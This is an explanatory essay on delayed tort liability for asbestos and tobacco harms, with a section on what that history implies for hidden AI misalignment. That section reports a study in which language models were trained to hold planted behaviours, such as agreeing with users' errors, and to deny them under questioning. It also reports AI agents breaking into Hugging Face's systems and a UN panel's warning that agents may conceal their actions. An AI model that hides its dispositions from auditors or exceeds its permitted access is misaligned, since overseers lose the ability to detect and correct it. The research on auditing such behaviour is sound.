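# Late liability for tobacco, asbestos and lead paint, and what it implies for hidden AI misalignment

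## What are latent harms, and what must a person prove to be compensated for one?

A latent harm is an injury that becomes noticeable only long after the exposure or event that caused it. Asbestos, for example, can cause mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs or abdomen. A person with mesothelioma may have breathed in the fibres forty years before the diagnosis, on several building sites, from insulation that several companies made. By contrast, a pedestrian hit by a car knows at once that she is hurt and when it happened, and she usually knows who was driving.

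Mesothelioma typically appears about forty years after first exposure to asbestos. *Mesothelioma risk after 40 years since first exposure to asbestos* pooled records on 22,048 people exposed at work or where they lived. Of these, 707 developed mesothelioma in the lining of the lungs, and for half of them more than 38 years had passed since first exposure. The median length of exposure was under four years, so most of these patients had probably been away from asbestos for decades when they fell ill. *Latency periods in asbestos-related mesothelioma of the pleura* (1997) found gaps of 14 to 72 years between first exposure and death among patients from around Trieste in Italy. Very short gaps seem not to occur. *Latent period for malignant mesothelioma of occupational origin* (1992) reviewed 1,105 cases and found none within ten years of first exposure.

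Tobacco and lead paint also injure people slowly. Americans harmed by asbestos, tobacco or lead paint sued the manufacturers, who paid decades after the first reports of danger or, in most of the lead paint cases, not at all. Compensation could be similarly delayed if AI systems do damage that nobody notices or can trace for a long time. The delays in the three older cases had both medical and legal causes, and explaining the legal ones requires some legal terms.

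### What a tort claim requires

A tort is a civil wrong, other than a breach of contract, for which a court can order compensation. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) lists three purposes of tort law: it compensates injured people, deters others from doing harm, and can punish. In the United States, tort law is mostly state law, and judges developed most of it case by case, so the same claim can succeed in one state and fail in another.

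The most common kind of tort is negligence, which means failure to take reasonable care. Suppose a driver looks at a phone instead of the road and hits someone. The plaintiff, the person who sues, has to prove four things:

- The driver owed her a duty of care, as motorists do to pedestrians.
- The driver breached that duty by being careless.
- She suffered damage of a kind that the law recognises, such as physical injury. Courts are more reluctant where the only loss is money.
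- The breach caused the damage.

Causation has two parts. The injury must be one that would not have happened without the breach, and the link between them must be direct enough that it makes sense to hold the defendant responsible, which normally rules out injuries that nobody could have foreseen. The plaintiff only has to show that all this is more likely than not, a standard known as the balance of probabilities.

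Causation is the easy part of the pedestrian's case. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts* (2005), a draft summary of the law by a private body of judges, lawyers and professors, explains that the crash and the broken leg are close together in time and place, that everyone knows crashes break legs, and that usually nothing else could explain the fracture. None of this holds for a disease that takes decades to develop and may have other causes, some of them unknown.

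Under strict liability, a plaintiff does not have to prove that the defendant was careless. Here it applies mainly to companies that sell defective products. CALI's *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition*, a casebook chapter, reproduces the rule that the American Law Institute endorsed in 1965 and that most states then adopted. Under that rule, the seller of a defective and unreasonably dangerous product is liable for the physical harm it causes, even if the seller "has exercised all possible care". One reason courts give is that a business can usually bear the loss, or insure against it, better than an injured customer can. But the plaintiff must still prove that the defect caused the injury, so strict liability does little to help a mesothelioma patient who cannot show whose asbestos fibres she inhaled.

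She also has to show that the product was defective. In 1998 the Institute divided defects into three types. A product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its intended design. It has a design defect if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risks and the product is not reasonably safe without that design. It can also be defective because the seller did not give reasonable instructions or warnings about foreseeable risks.

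Courts enforce the distinctions between these categories. In *Ford Motor Co. v. Ledesma* (2007), which the same chapter reprints, a jury had awarded $215,380 to the owner of a pickup truck whose rear axle came loose. The Supreme Court of Texas ordered a new trial because the trial judge had not asked the jury whether the truck departed from Ford's own specifications. A cigarette made exactly as planned has no manufacturing defect, even if it kills smokers. A design claim is also difficult when the material itself is dangerous, because the plaintiff may have to describe a safer version of the product. The remaining option is to claim that the manufacturer failed to warn of the danger.

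Failure to warn falls between the other two ideas. It is part of product liability, which people often call strict, but it covers only *foreseeable* risks and requires only *reasonable* warnings, so the parties still argue about what the company knew or should have known, and when. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) describes product liability as a mix of standards, some strict and some close to negligence, that varies by state. A plaintiff may also have to prove that a proper warning would have prevented her injury, and the company can respond that she would have kept using the product anyway.

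### Whether it can cause the disease, and whether it did

In disease cases, lawyers usually split causation into two questions: whether a substance can cause the kind of injury at issue (general causation), and whether it caused this person's injury (specific causation).

The two questions call for different evidence. In *Reference Guide on Epidemiology*, Green, Freedman and Gordis (2011) cite the 1950s research by Doll, Hill and others on smoking and lung cancer as an example of work on the general question. Such studies compare how often a disease occurs in people with and without an exposure. If the disease is more common in the exposed group, and errors or other differences between the groups do not explain the excess, scientists may conclude that the exposure causes the disease. That conclusion applies to the group as a whole. Some of its members would have fallen ill anyway, and the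 study cannot identify them.

Occasionally a disease has only one cause. Lawyers call it a "signature" of the substance, and a patient who proves exposure has proved most of the case. Mesothelioma is fairly close to being a signature of asbestos. Lung cancer is not, since smoking, asbestos and radon can all cause it, and when a smoker who worked with asbestos sues, the tobacco and asbestos companies may blame each other. Even with a signature disease, the patient must identify the manufacturer.

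Writers disagree slightly about how rigid the split is. Sanders, Faigman and colleagues write in *Differential Etiology* that the plaintiff must prove both halves in every toxic-substance case. The American Law Institute draft treats the halves as a way to organise the analysis, and a court may not always need to consider them separately. The difference seems small in practice when the evidence consists of group studies, because the draft also requires proof of both halves in those cases.

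Assembling this evidence takes time. The National Academies' *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* (2025), written to help judges, has separate guides to measuring exposure, toxicology and epidemiology, because a single case may need all three. Nobody may deliberately give people a suspected poison, so epidemiologists mostly have to observe exposures they do not control. If the disease takes decades to appear, a valid study has to wait until it does. The American Law Institute's draft points out that some plaintiffs therefore have to go to court long before the research exists. Courts have responded to these gaps in the evidence by developing ways to reason from a group to one person and to handle unknown makers and late claims.

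### Documents, settlements and punishment

An injured person usually starts without the company's files. Each side must hand over relevant documents during pre-trial disclosure, which American lawyers call discovery. The federal rule, in *Title V. Disclosures and Discovery (Rules 26-37)*, covers any matter that is relevant to a claim or defence and proportional to the needs of the case, except privileged material, such as confidential legal advice. Because the plaintiff sees the documents only after filing suit, someone who has no reason to suspect a company never gets to see them.

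Most suits end in a settlement, in which the defendant agrees to pay something and the plaintiff drops the claim. Settling spares both sides an expensive trial, but no judge decides the disputed point, so the next plaintiff may face the same uncertainty. As van der Merwe and colleagues note, new tort law develops slowly when the great majority of viable claims settle.

Courts award punitive damages on top of compensation, to punish and deter. The Congressional Research Service describes them as exceptional, for particularly egregious behaviour, and notes that statutes and the Constitution can limit them. Knowledge matters here too, since a company that did not know its product was dangerous has less to fear from punitive damages than one that knew and kept quiet.

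### Latency and legal lag

Two delays separate exposure from payment. Latency is the time from exposure to noticeable injury, and legal lag is the time from injury to payment by the responsible party.

A hypothetical insulation worker first breathes asbestos in 1950, falls ill in 1988 and receives a settlement from the company in 1996. Of the 46 years between first exposure and payment, 38 are latency and only eight are legal lag.

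The distinction between latency and legal lag matters because they have different causes. For mesothelioma, biology sets the latency, and court reform cannot change it. Legal lag depends on rules of proof, time limits, the state of the science and how hard the defendant fights, and people can change at least some of these. Better rules might have made a large difference if most of a fifty-year delay was legal lag, but if most of it was latency, faster courts would barely have helped, and only measures that took effect before the injuries appeared could have protected people.

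A long latency tends to lengthen the legal lag, because by the time a patient falls ill, her employment records may be gone, her workmates dead and the manufacturer out of business. The first people to fall ill have the hardest time, because they sue when there is still little scientific evidence. Later victims can use the studies and court rulings that the earlier cases produced, so the legal lag can shrink over the life of a product while the latency stays the same.

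Meanwhile the product stays on sale. In the invented example, the company could have sold asbestos for 46 years before it paid this worker anything, and most of the people it exposed in the last few decades of that period would not yet have been ill. A judgment in 1996 might change what the company does next, but it comes too late to prevent those exposures. The company's incentive to take precautions in 1950 depends on the whole 46-year delay and on whether anyone will still be able to prove the case in 1996.

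### Hidden misalignment, and the question it raises

An AI system has hidden misalignment when it is disposed to pursue aims its developer did not intend, and testing and ordinary use do not reveal this. To build examples of something like this, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, trained 56 language models to have one of 14 unwanted behaviours each, then trained all of them further not to admit to it when asked. In one of the behaviours, the model defers to users who are wrong, going along with small mistakes and endorsing serious ones.

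Suppose a woman has misread the dose of a medicine she takes every day, and she checks it with a chatbot that has this disposition. The chatbot agrees with her. Two years later her kidneys fail. Her doctors may attribute the failure to her own mistake or to ordinary kidney disease, and if anyone finds the conversation, it will look like a single wrong answer. She could not learn from it that the same model has been agreeing with thousands of other people in the same way.

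The *AuditBench* experiments tested how hard such a disposition is to find. A second language model acted as investigator, questioning each model and then making ten guesses at the planted behaviour. It identified the deference in 17 of 64 attempts with ordinary conversation alone, and in 41 of 64 with summaries of a large batch of longer test conversations. Some other behaviours were much easier to find. The investigator reliably caught models that try to make users emotionally attached to them, because this behaviour shows in normal conversation. Across all the behaviours, it succeeded 35.5% of the time with conversation alone and 58.0% with the best tool. The investigator was a fairly small model, and a stronger one would probably do better. The researchers planted the behaviours themselves, so these figures do not show how often a developer would produce one by accident.

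Some evidence suggests that unintended aims arise by accident. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a United Nations body of 40 experts, warns in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and conceal their actions. It bases this warning on the Hugging Face breach and other incidents. People noticed the breach, so it is not itself a case of misalignment that stayed hidden.

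If a developer's product did slow or untraceable damage, would the prospect of lawsuits make the developer careful in time?

People who trust liability more can argue that tort law already applies to AI developers, needs no new agency, and can change a company's behaviour before anyone is hurt, because the company fears a large judgment. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) object in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* that the panel treated the breach as a technical mystery while "sidelining tried-and-tested corporate liability".

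The doubters reply that a victim must first trace the harm to a developer, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes as difficult when developers, application builders and users share responsibility. They add that a judgment may take years and can never recover more than the company owns. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, goes further and calls tort liability "actively perverse" in some respects, because a developer that fears being sued has a reason not to look for dangers in its models.

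## How long did it take for lawsuits against tobacco companies to succeed?

Researchers published strong evidence that smoking causes lung cancer in 1950, and the first smoker sued a tobacco company in 1954. In 1995, an American jury awarded the first damages that a cigarette company ended up paying. State governments sued over their own medical bills and succeeded much faster. Mississippi filed the first such case in 1994, and by the end of 1998 the industry had agreed to pay the fifty states about $246 billion.

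### The 1950 studies

Recorded deaths from lung cancer in England and Wales rose from 612 in 1922 to 9,287 in 1947. Some doctors thought better diagnosis explained most of the rise. Others suspected tobacco, car exhaust or the tar on new roads. In *Smoking and Carcinoma of the Lung*, Doll and Hill (1950) investigated with a case-control study, which compared the habits of people who already had lung cancer with those of similar people who did not.

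Twenty London hospitals told the researchers when a cancer patient came in. Interviewers asked 709 lung cancer patients how much they had smoked and when they had started. For each one, they also questioned a patient of the same sex and about the same age, usually in the same hospital, who had a disease other than cancer.

Of the 649 men with lung cancer, two were non-smokers, compared with 27 of the 649 men in the other group. The difference looks small because nearly all the men had smoked, but there were about 324 smokers for each non-smoker among the cancer patients and only 23 among the rest. Dividing the first ratio by the second gives 14, which for a rare disease is close to the relative risk, the rate of the disease among the exposed divided by the rate among the unexposed. Thun, in *When truth is unwelcome*, gives this figure in retrospect, since the method was not available in 1950.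 Doll and Hill did see that risk rose with the amount smoked. Among the male smokers with lung cancer, 26.0% smoked the equivalent of 25 or more cigarettes a day, against 13.5% in the comparison group.

The interviewers usually knew who had lung cancer and might have pressed those patients harder about smoking. Doll and Hill could check for this bias because some of the diagnoses turned out to be wrong. The interviewers had believed that 209 people had lung cancer who did not, and the smoking habits they recorded for these people were similar to those of the other patients without the disease. Biased interviewing would have made them similar to those of the lung cancer patients. Doll and Hill also noted that smoking always came before the illness, and they could think of nothing likely to cause both. They concluded that smoking was "an important factor" in lung cancer.

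Wynder and Graham had published a similar American study a few months earlier. Of 605 men with lung cancer, 1.3% were non-smokers and 51.2% smoked more than 20 cigarettes a day. Among comparable hospital patients, the figures were 14.6% and 19.1%. Three smaller studies with similar findings came out within the same nine months.

Doctors and scientists mostly resisted the conclusion, partly, Thun suggests, because most of them smoked. Researchers answered the doubts with cohort studies, which follow smokers and non-smokers over time and count the deaths. A committee advising the US Surgeon General had 25 case-control studies and seven cohort studies to draw on when it declared in 1964 that smoking causes lung cancer. In the cohort studies, smokers died of lung cancer about 10.8 times as often as non-smokers, according to *Two Surgeon General's reports on smoking and cancer*. Even if "strong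 evidence" is dated to 1964 rather than 1950, it took another 31 years to reach the first verdict that a company paid.

### 1954 to 1973: nobody could have known

In *Epidemiology of the third wave of tobacco litigation in the United States*, Douglas, Davis and Beasley date the three waves of American tobacco suits to 1954–1973, 1983–1992 and 1994 onwards. The first wave began on 10 March 1954, when Ira Lowe, a factory worker with lung cancer, sued R.J. Reynolds in St. Louis. His suit failed without going to trial.

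Early plaintiffs usually claimed that the company had negligently failed to warn them and that it had breached an implied warranty, the unstated promise that goods are fit for their ordinary use (Engstrom and Rabin, 2021, *Pursuing Public Health Through Litigation*). The companies replied that nobody had conclusively shown that cigarettes cause cancer. They had told the public much the same thing in January 1954, in a full-page advertisement that ran in 448 newspapers.

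Even if a jury accepted that smoking caused the plaintiff's illness, tobacco companies could argue that they were not at fault, because a company has no duty to warn of a danger it could not have foreseen. An early plaintiff who fell ill in 1954 had done most of his smoking before 1950, so the evidence that smoking caused his illness came too late to show that the company should have warned him.

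A few plaintiffs kept going for years. Otto Pritchard sued Liggett & Myers in October 1954 and went through two trials and two appeals. He gave up more than a decade after filing, with a third trial approaching.

The companies wanted every plaintiff to expect the same experience as Pritchard's. They resolved never to settle, and to fight each case through every possible appeal. R.J. Reynolds explained in a 1980 internal memo that if the industry lost or settled even one case, thousands of other smokers would file claims. So it made sense for a company to spend far more on defeating a claim than the claim was worth. The plaintiff, who had only his own damages to gain, could not sensibly match that spending.

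The nature of the cases made it easy for tobacco companies to run up plaintiffs' costs. A plaintiff needed experts in pathology, cancer, epidemiology and advertising. The companies' lawyers questioned him under oath for days, then questioned his family, neighbours and childhood friends. One woman dropped her suits after lawyers questioned her for days about matters including her infertility and her adopted son's suicide. Meanwhile, the companies refused to answer simple questions about themselves. Judges often ordered plaintiffs' lawyers to keep any company papers they obtained confidential, so the next lawyer, typically working alone, had to start from nothing.

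Engstrom and Rabin cite estimates of about 275 to 813 suits against tobacco companies in the four decades up to the mid-1990s. Only around two dozen reached a courtroom. R.J. Reynolds counted 127 suits between 1954 and mid-1980, of which eight went to trial.

### 1983 to 1992: everybody knew

By the 1980s the companies could no longer credibly base their defence on doubts about causation. *Tobacco Litigation, E-Cigarettes, and the Cigarette Endgame* describes how the industry, after years of denying the risks, began to argue that they were common knowledge and that anyone who smoked had therefore chosen to accept them. Lawyers call this defence assumption of risk. It was hard to reconcile with the companies' continuing public denials, but juries tended to believe that smokers were responsible for their own habits.

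The law had become somewhat more favorable to plaintiffs in the meantime. Most states had adopted strict liability for defective products. Many had also replaced contributory negligence, under which a plaintiff partly at fault could recover nothing, with comparative fault, under which a jury reduces the award by the plaintiff's share of the blame. In New Jersey, however, a plaintiff more than half to blame still got nothing.

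The mild warning label on cigarette packets also helped the companies in court. Congress required a label in 1965, and it appeared the next year. *Warning Labels as a Public Health Intervention* recounts how the industry lobbied to weaken it. Early proposals mentioned cancer, heart disease and death, but the final text said only that smoking "may be hazardous to your health". The industry also persuaded Congress to bar states and cities from requiring their own warnings. When smokers sued, the companies could use the label as evidence that smokers knew the risk, and could argue that the federal law behind it displaced all state lawsuits about warnings.

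*Cipollone v. Liggett Group* tested all of these defences. Rose Cipollone began smoking Liggett's Chesterfields at sixteen. In 1955 she switched to another Liggett brand because its filter seemed healthier, and later to Philip Morris and Lorillard brands that she hoped were safer. Doctors found cancer in her right lung in 1981. She sued the three companies in August 1983 and died in October 1984, and her husband Antonio continued the case.

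The first dispute was over pre-emption, the rule that federal law overrides conflicting state law. The companies argued that a damages award for a poor warning would in effect force them to print a stronger one, something only Congress could require. The trial judge rejected this argument in 1984. An appeals court reversed him in 1986, so the later trial on failure to warn covered only what Liggett had done before 1966.

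In June 1988, after a four-month trial, the jury cleared all three companies of fraud and conspiracy. It found that Liggett should have warned smokers before 1966 and that this failure had contributed to Rose Cipollone's death. But it also judged her 80% responsible, which barred damages on that claim under New Jersey law, according to the *Tulane Law Review*'s article on *Cipollone v. Liggett Group, Inc*. The jury awarded Antonio Cipollone $400,000 on a different claim, breach of express warranty, because Liggett had broken explicit promises in its advertisements. This was the only verdict for a plaintiff in the first two waves.

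Liggett never paid the award. An appeals court threw it out in 1990 in a dispute over whether Rose Cipollone had relied on the company's advertisements. Her husband, Antonio, died days later, and their son took over the lawsuit.

The Supreme Court decided the pre-emption question in June 1992, in *Cipollone v. Liggett Group, Inc.* Seven justices held that the 1965 law governed what officials could require on packets and did not bar claims for damages. The Court split over a revised law of 1969, which had broader wording. Three justices thought that all the family's claims survived it, two thought that none did, and the other four took a middle position, which decided the case. Smokers could no longer sue over a failure to warn in advertising or promotion after 1969, but they could still sue over broken promises, deliberate lies or a conspiracy to hide the danger.

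The family dropped the case in November 1992, although they had mostly won on paper and a retrial was months away. Their lawyers had spent more than $500,000 out of pocket, not counting their own time, on a claim for which the jury had awarded $400,000. A lawyer for Philip Morris said the outcome showed how difficult and expensive such cases were. In a similar suit, *Haines v. Liggett Group*, the costs passed $5 million and the plaintiff's law firm asked the court for permission to withdraw.

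Together, the defences left very little room for a successful warning claim. For the years before the 1950s, companies could argue that the danger was unforeseeable. After 1966 cigarette packs carried a warning label, and after 1969 federal law barred most of the claim. The Cipollone jury blamed Liggett for the years in between, but it blamed the smoker more.

### Why the states succeeded

The third wave of lawsuits began in 1994, after leaks of internal company documents and a federal inquiry into how manufacturers controlled nicotine. Lawyers tried two ways around the companies' old defences almost at once.

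The first was a class action, *Castano v. American Tobacco*, filed in March 1994 for as many as 90 million smokers. It treated addiction as the injury, so the lawyers did not have to prove what had caused each person's cancer. About sixty law firms put in $100,000 each, many of which had gained wealth and experience from asbestos cases. The trial judge allowed the class, but an appeals court broke it up in 1996 because the smokers came from every state and state laws differed too much for a single trial.

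The second was Mississippi's suit of 23 May 1994. Its attorney general, Mike Moore, asked for the money the state had spent on treating poor smokers. Engstrom and Rabin explain that this helped because the state had never bought or smoked a cigarette, so the companies could not blame the plaintiff's habit or question its childhood friends. Moore argued that the industry had wronged the public by deceiving it and had left taxpayers with the bill, rather than bringing a product liability claim. Private lawyers ran the case for a share of any winnings, which gave the state the money and expertise that smokers suing alone had lacked.

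It is less clear whether the theory was sound. The state had these costs only because smokers had fallen ill, and one could argue that its claim should face the same defences as the smokers' own claims. Engstrom and Rabin call the idea of a separate state interest "wholly untested". But judges in Mississippi and Minnesota refused to dismiss the suits in 1995, which was enough to open the companies' files to pre-trial disclosure. Most other states had sued by the summer of 1997. The industry now faced dozens of well-funded opponents, and its legal fees exceeded $600 million a year.

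In June 1997 the tobacco companies and a group of state attorneys general agreed on a $368.5 billion national plan that would have protected the industry from future class actions. The plan needed approval from Congress and never got it. The four largest companies, Philip Morris, R.J. Reynolds, Brown & Williamson and Lorillard, then settled with the states closest to trial. Mississippi settled first, in July 1997, for $3.4 billion over 25 years. Florida and Texas followed, and Minnesota settled in May 1998 during closing arguments. The four settlements totaled about $40 billion.

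The other 46 states signed the Master Settlement Agreement on 23 November 1998. Its main terms were:

- The companies would pay the states about $206 billion over the first 25 years, and would go on making annual payments indefinitely.
- They would stop marketing to young people, take down billboards and end advertising on public transport.
- They would close three industry bodies, including the Tobacco Institute and the Council for Tobacco Research, fund an anti-smoking foundation, and publish documents they had disclosed in the litigation.
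- The states would give up their claims for past medical costs.

The annual payments fall if the companies sell fewer cigarettes, so they work rather like a tax on future smoking. The agreement did not require states to spend the money on health, and it paid nothing to smokers, who remained free to sue.

Small manufacturers outside the agreement could undercut the others, take their profits and be judgment-proof, or unable to pay damages, by the time their customers fell ill. All the settling states therefore passed a law that makes such companies either join or fund their liability before injuries appear, by setting aside money for each cigarette sold (about 1.9 cents from 2007, before adjusting for inflation). The money can be spent only on judgments and settlements, and the company gets back whatever remains after 25 years.

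No jury ever decided one of the state cases, so the courts never fully tested the theory behind the largest payments in American tort history. The federal government sued in 1999, partly to recover medical costs through a similar claim, but a judge dismissed that part of the case in 2000.

### Smokers in court after 1994

Individual smokers began to win in the mid-1990s. *Horowitz v. Lorillard*, which a jury decided in 1995, and *Carter v. Brown & Williamson*, decided in 1996, were the first two cases in which a plaintiff received money after all appeals. *Horowitz* was unusual for a tobacco case because the smoker had mesothelioma from an asbestos filter in Kent cigarettes, and the filter's supplier shared the liability. Grady Carter, a former air-traffic controller who lost half a lung to cancer, won $750,000 in the first ordinary lung cancer verdict to survive appeal.

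Fewer verdicts followed than some people had expected, and wearing opponents down evidently still worked fairly well for the tobacco companies. Douglas and colleagues counted 75 cases that reached a verdict between 1995 and 2005. Plaintiffs won 31 of them, but only seven had received any money, $115 million in total including interest. Judges often cut the biggest awards. In *Boeken v. Philip Morris*, a jury awarded $3 billion in 2001, which the courts cut to $55.5 million. Philip Morris's parent company and R.J. Reynolds together spent about $2.5 billion on tobacco litigation from 2000 to 2004, more than twenty times what the winning plaintiffs had collected over the whole period.

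Florida is the exception. *Engle v. Liggett Group* began in 1994 as a nationwide class action for sick smokers, and the courts narrowed it to Florida residents. Unlike *Castano*, it reached a jury, which awarded $12.7 million in compensation and $144.8 billion in punitive damages. The Florida Supreme Court threw out the judgment in 2006 and ruled that the smokers must sue one by one. But it let them rely on several of the jury's findings: that smoking causes a list of diseases, that nicotine is addictive, and that the companies had concealed what they knew.

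The first trial had settled general causation, that smoking can cause disease, for everyone in the class. Each smoker still had to prove specific causation, that smoking had caused their own illness, and those claiming fraud also had to show that they had relied on the companies' deceptions. About 4,000 people sued. By October 2018 the companies had paid more than $800 million in these follow-on cases and still faced 2,300 of them. Even with general causation settled, smokers won only half of the cases that reached a verdict. Engstrom and Rabin report that of 258 cases tried by July 2019, each side had won 102, and 54 had ended in mistrials.

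### The racketeering judgment and Canada

The remaining claims in the federal government's 1999 case relied on the Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations Act, which lets the government sue people who run an enterprise through a pattern of fraud. The trial lasted nine months. On 17 August 2006, Judge Gladys Kessler ruled that the companies had "lied, misrepresented, and deceived the American public" about the health effects of smoking. She ordered them to publish corrections and to stop using terms such as "light" and "low tar".

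The judge could not make the tobacco companies hand over their profits because an appeals court had ruled in 2005 that the racketeering law allows only remedies that prevent future wrongdoing. The government won the case but received no damages, although it had once hoped to recover about $289 billion.

Smokers in Quebec, Canada, began two class actions in the late 1990s. They won in 2015, when a court awarded about C$15 billion to some 100,000 smokers and former smokers, according to Insurance Journal's *Canada Court Approves $23 Billion Settlement to End Big Tobacco Lawsuits* (2025). An appeals court upheld the decision in March 2019. The three companies, Imperial Tobacco Canada, JTI-Macdonald and Rothmans, Benson & Hedges, responded by seeking protection from their creditors. *Perspective on Cancer Control* reports that this froze the award and the lawsuits of all ten provinces, which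 sought more than C$500 billion in total.

After six years of negotiation, an Ontario court approved a settlement of C$32.5 billion on 6 March 2025. Lici (2025), in *Historic settlement approved, tobacco companies live on*, puts the total claims at roughly C$1 trillion, far more than the companies could pay, so their creditors agreed to about three cents on the dollar, spread over 20 years. More than C$24 billion goes to the provinces and territories. The Quebec smokers share a little over C$4 billion, less than a third of what the trial court had awarded them, according to CHCH's *Ontario court approves $32B tobacco settlement*. Many of them had died by the time the settlement was approved. "The wait, for many, has been intolerable," the judge said in a ruling quoted by Western Standard.

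### The timeline

Latency explains only part of these delays. Doll and Hill put the gap between taking up smoking and falling ill at 20 to 50 years, so most people who started in the 1950s would not have become ill before the 1970s. But lung cancer was already killing more than 25,000 Americans a year in the mid-1950s, and many of them could have sued when Lowe did. For those patients and their families, the delay after 1954 was legal, and almost none of them ever won a case.

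| Event | Date | Years after 1950 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First strong evidence (Doll and Hill; Wynder and Graham) | 1950 | 0 |
| First suit (Lowe) | March 1954 | 4 |
| First verdict for a plaintiff (Cipollone, $400,000, never paid) | June 1988 | 38 |
| First state suit (Mississippi) | May 1994 | 44 |
| First verdict that led to payment, after appeals (Horowitz, asbestos filter) | 1995 | 45 |
| First ordinary lung cancer verdict that led to payment, after appeals (Carter) | 1996 | 46 |
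| First state settlement with the four largest companies (Mississippi, $3.4 billion) | July 1997 | 47 |
| Master Settlement Agreement ($206 billion) | November 1998 | 48 |
| Florida ruling that opened the Engle follow-on cases | 2006 | 56 |
| Federal racketeering judgment (no damages) | August 2006 | 56 |
| Canadian settlement (C$32.5 billion) | March 2025 | 75 |

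## How long did it take for lawsuits over asbestos to succeed?

People with asbestos diseases began to win in court more than twenty years before smokers did. British inspectors published clear evidence in 1930 that asbestos dust scars the lungs. In 1966 an insulation worker became the first in his trade to sue the manufacturers, and in 1973 a federal appeals court upheld a verdict for another insulation worker, Clarence Borel. Hundreds of thousands of people then sued. Many main manufacturers went bankrupt, and claimants often collected only a small part of what those companies owed them.

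### From textile factories to building sites

Asbestos is a group of minerals that split into fine, fireproof fibres. Manufacturers wove the fibres into cloth and mixed them into cement and pipe insulation. People who breathe enough asbestos dust can develop asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs that keeps getting worse after exposure stops and can be fatal. In 1924, an English doctor named Cooke described a case in a person who had woven asbestos for twenty years.

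The British government then sent a medical inspector, Merewether, and an engineer, Price, to find out how common the disease was. They reported in 1930 that 95 of the 363 textile workers Merewether examined had scarred lungs. None of the 89 people with less than five years in the industry had the disease, compared with 17 of the 21 who had worked there for twenty years or more. The true rates were probably higher, because Merewether saw only people still at work. British rules on dust followed in 1931, but they covered the factories that made asbestos products, not the building sites and shipyards where workers cut and fitted them.

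The first American compensation claim for an asbestos disease dates from 1927, and American doctors accepted the danger soon afterwards. Doctors had reported asbestosis in insulation workers by 1934, and in 1938 the US Public Health Service documented the risk in textile factories. Judge John Minor Wisdom reviewed this evidence in *Borel v. Fibreboard Paper Products Corporation* (1973), the Fifth Circuit appeal that Clarence Borel's family won.

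A 1945 survey of Navy shipyards gave insulation workers false reassurance. The researchers found only three cases of asbestosis and called the work "a relatively safe operation". But 95% of the men had worked in the trade for less than ten years, and asbestosis usually takes ten to twenty years to show. The researchers did caution that steadier exposure to heavy dust would have produced many more cases.

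Evidence about cancer came later still. In 1955 Richard Doll, who had co-written the 1950 London smoking study, published a study that followed 113 men who had worked in an asbestos factory for at least twenty years. Eleven had died of lung cancer, compared with about one expected from national death rates. In 1960 Wagner and two colleagues described 33 people with mesothelioma in South Africa, nearly all of whom had probably breathed asbestos from mines in the Cape.

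Irving Selikoff, a New York doctor, settled the question of whether asbestos endangered insulation workers. Using union membership records, he and two colleagues traced 632 men who had joined the trade before 1943 and counted their deaths through 1962. Forty-five had died of cancer of the lung or its lining, compared with the 6.6 expected from the death rates of American men in general. Smoking could hardly explain a sevenfold excess, since most of the men in the comparison smoked too. Four of the dead had mesothelioma, which is so rare that a group of this size would normally have no cases, and another twelve had died of asbestosis.

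The same team X-rayed 1,117 members of the union and found signs of asbestosis in almost half. About 10% of the men who had started work less than ten years earlier had abnormal X-rays, compared with 94% of those who had started at least forty years earlier. These results explain why the Navy survey had found so little asbestosis.

### Suing the manufacturer instead of the employer

American law mostly prevented injured workers from suing their employers, the most obvious defendants. Between 1911 and 1948, every state adopted workers' compensation, under which an employee hurt at work receives fixed benefits without proving that anyone was careless, and in exchange gives up the right to sue the employer. The benefits cover medical bills and part of the lost wages, but not pain. Many of the early laws covered only accidents, and some that did cover disease set deadlines that would pass before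 a slow illness appeared.

This bargain protected only the employer. Insulation workers usually worked for contractors that bought their materials from other companies, so they could still bring product liability claims against the manufacturers. Workers who fell ill in a manufacturer's own factory could not sue the manufacturer, because it was their employer. The early suits therefore came from insulation workers, although the medical evidence about factory workers was decades older.

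Lawyers in several states later found exceptions to the bar on suing employers. In 1980, for example, the Supreme Court of California let an employee of Johns-Manville, the largest asbestos manufacturer, sue the company for allegedly hiding his illness from him while it got worse.

Ward Stephenson, a lawyer in Orange, Texas, brought the first insulation worker's suit in 1966, for Claude Tomplait. The case went to trial in May 1969, and the jury sided with the manufacturers. That October, Stephenson sued again for another client.

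### Borel v. Fibreboard

Clarence Borel had worked with insulation since 1936, mostly in Texas. He testified before trial that by the end of a day he was blowing dust out of his nostrils "by handfuls". He and his workmates knew the dust was unpleasant and sometimes argued about whether it was dangerous. The usual answer was that it dissolved in the lungs. His employers supplied no respirators in the early years, and the ones he later tried were too hot to wear and did not keep all the dust out.

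In 1964 a doctor examining Borel for an insurance policy noticed that his lungs looked cloudy on an X-ray and advised him to avoid asbestos dust as much as he could. A lung biopsy in January 1969 showed asbestosis. The following year surgeons removed his right lung and found mesothelioma. Borel died before the trial, and his widow continued the case.

Stephenson had sued eleven manufacturers, four of which settled for a total of about $20,900. The jury found most of the others negligent, but it also found that Borel had been careless about his own safety, which barred the negligence claim under Texas law at the time. The jury also found for Borel on strict liability, a claim his carelessness did not affect. It set the damages at $79,436, or about $58,500 after deducting the settlements.

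Six companies appealed. Like the tobacco companies in this period, they mainly argued that the danger had been unforeseeable, in their case until Selikoff published his results on insulation workers. The Fifth Circuit rejected this argument, holding manufacturers to the knowledge of an expert. It ruled that a manufacturer must keep up with the science on its product, is presumed to know what researchers have published, and must also do its own tests. None of the six had tested how its insulation affected the people who installed it.

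Meeting this standard was much easier for a plaintiff than proving what a company's managers actually knew. Stephenson could use medical journals that anyone could find in a library. ELR's *Borel v. Fibreboard Paper Prods. Corp* (1973), a law reporter's summary of the decision, states that the relevant knowledge had been public for more than thirty years. The Sumner Simpson letters, in which asbestos executives of the 1930s discussed keeping the danger quiet, surfaced only later in the 1970s.

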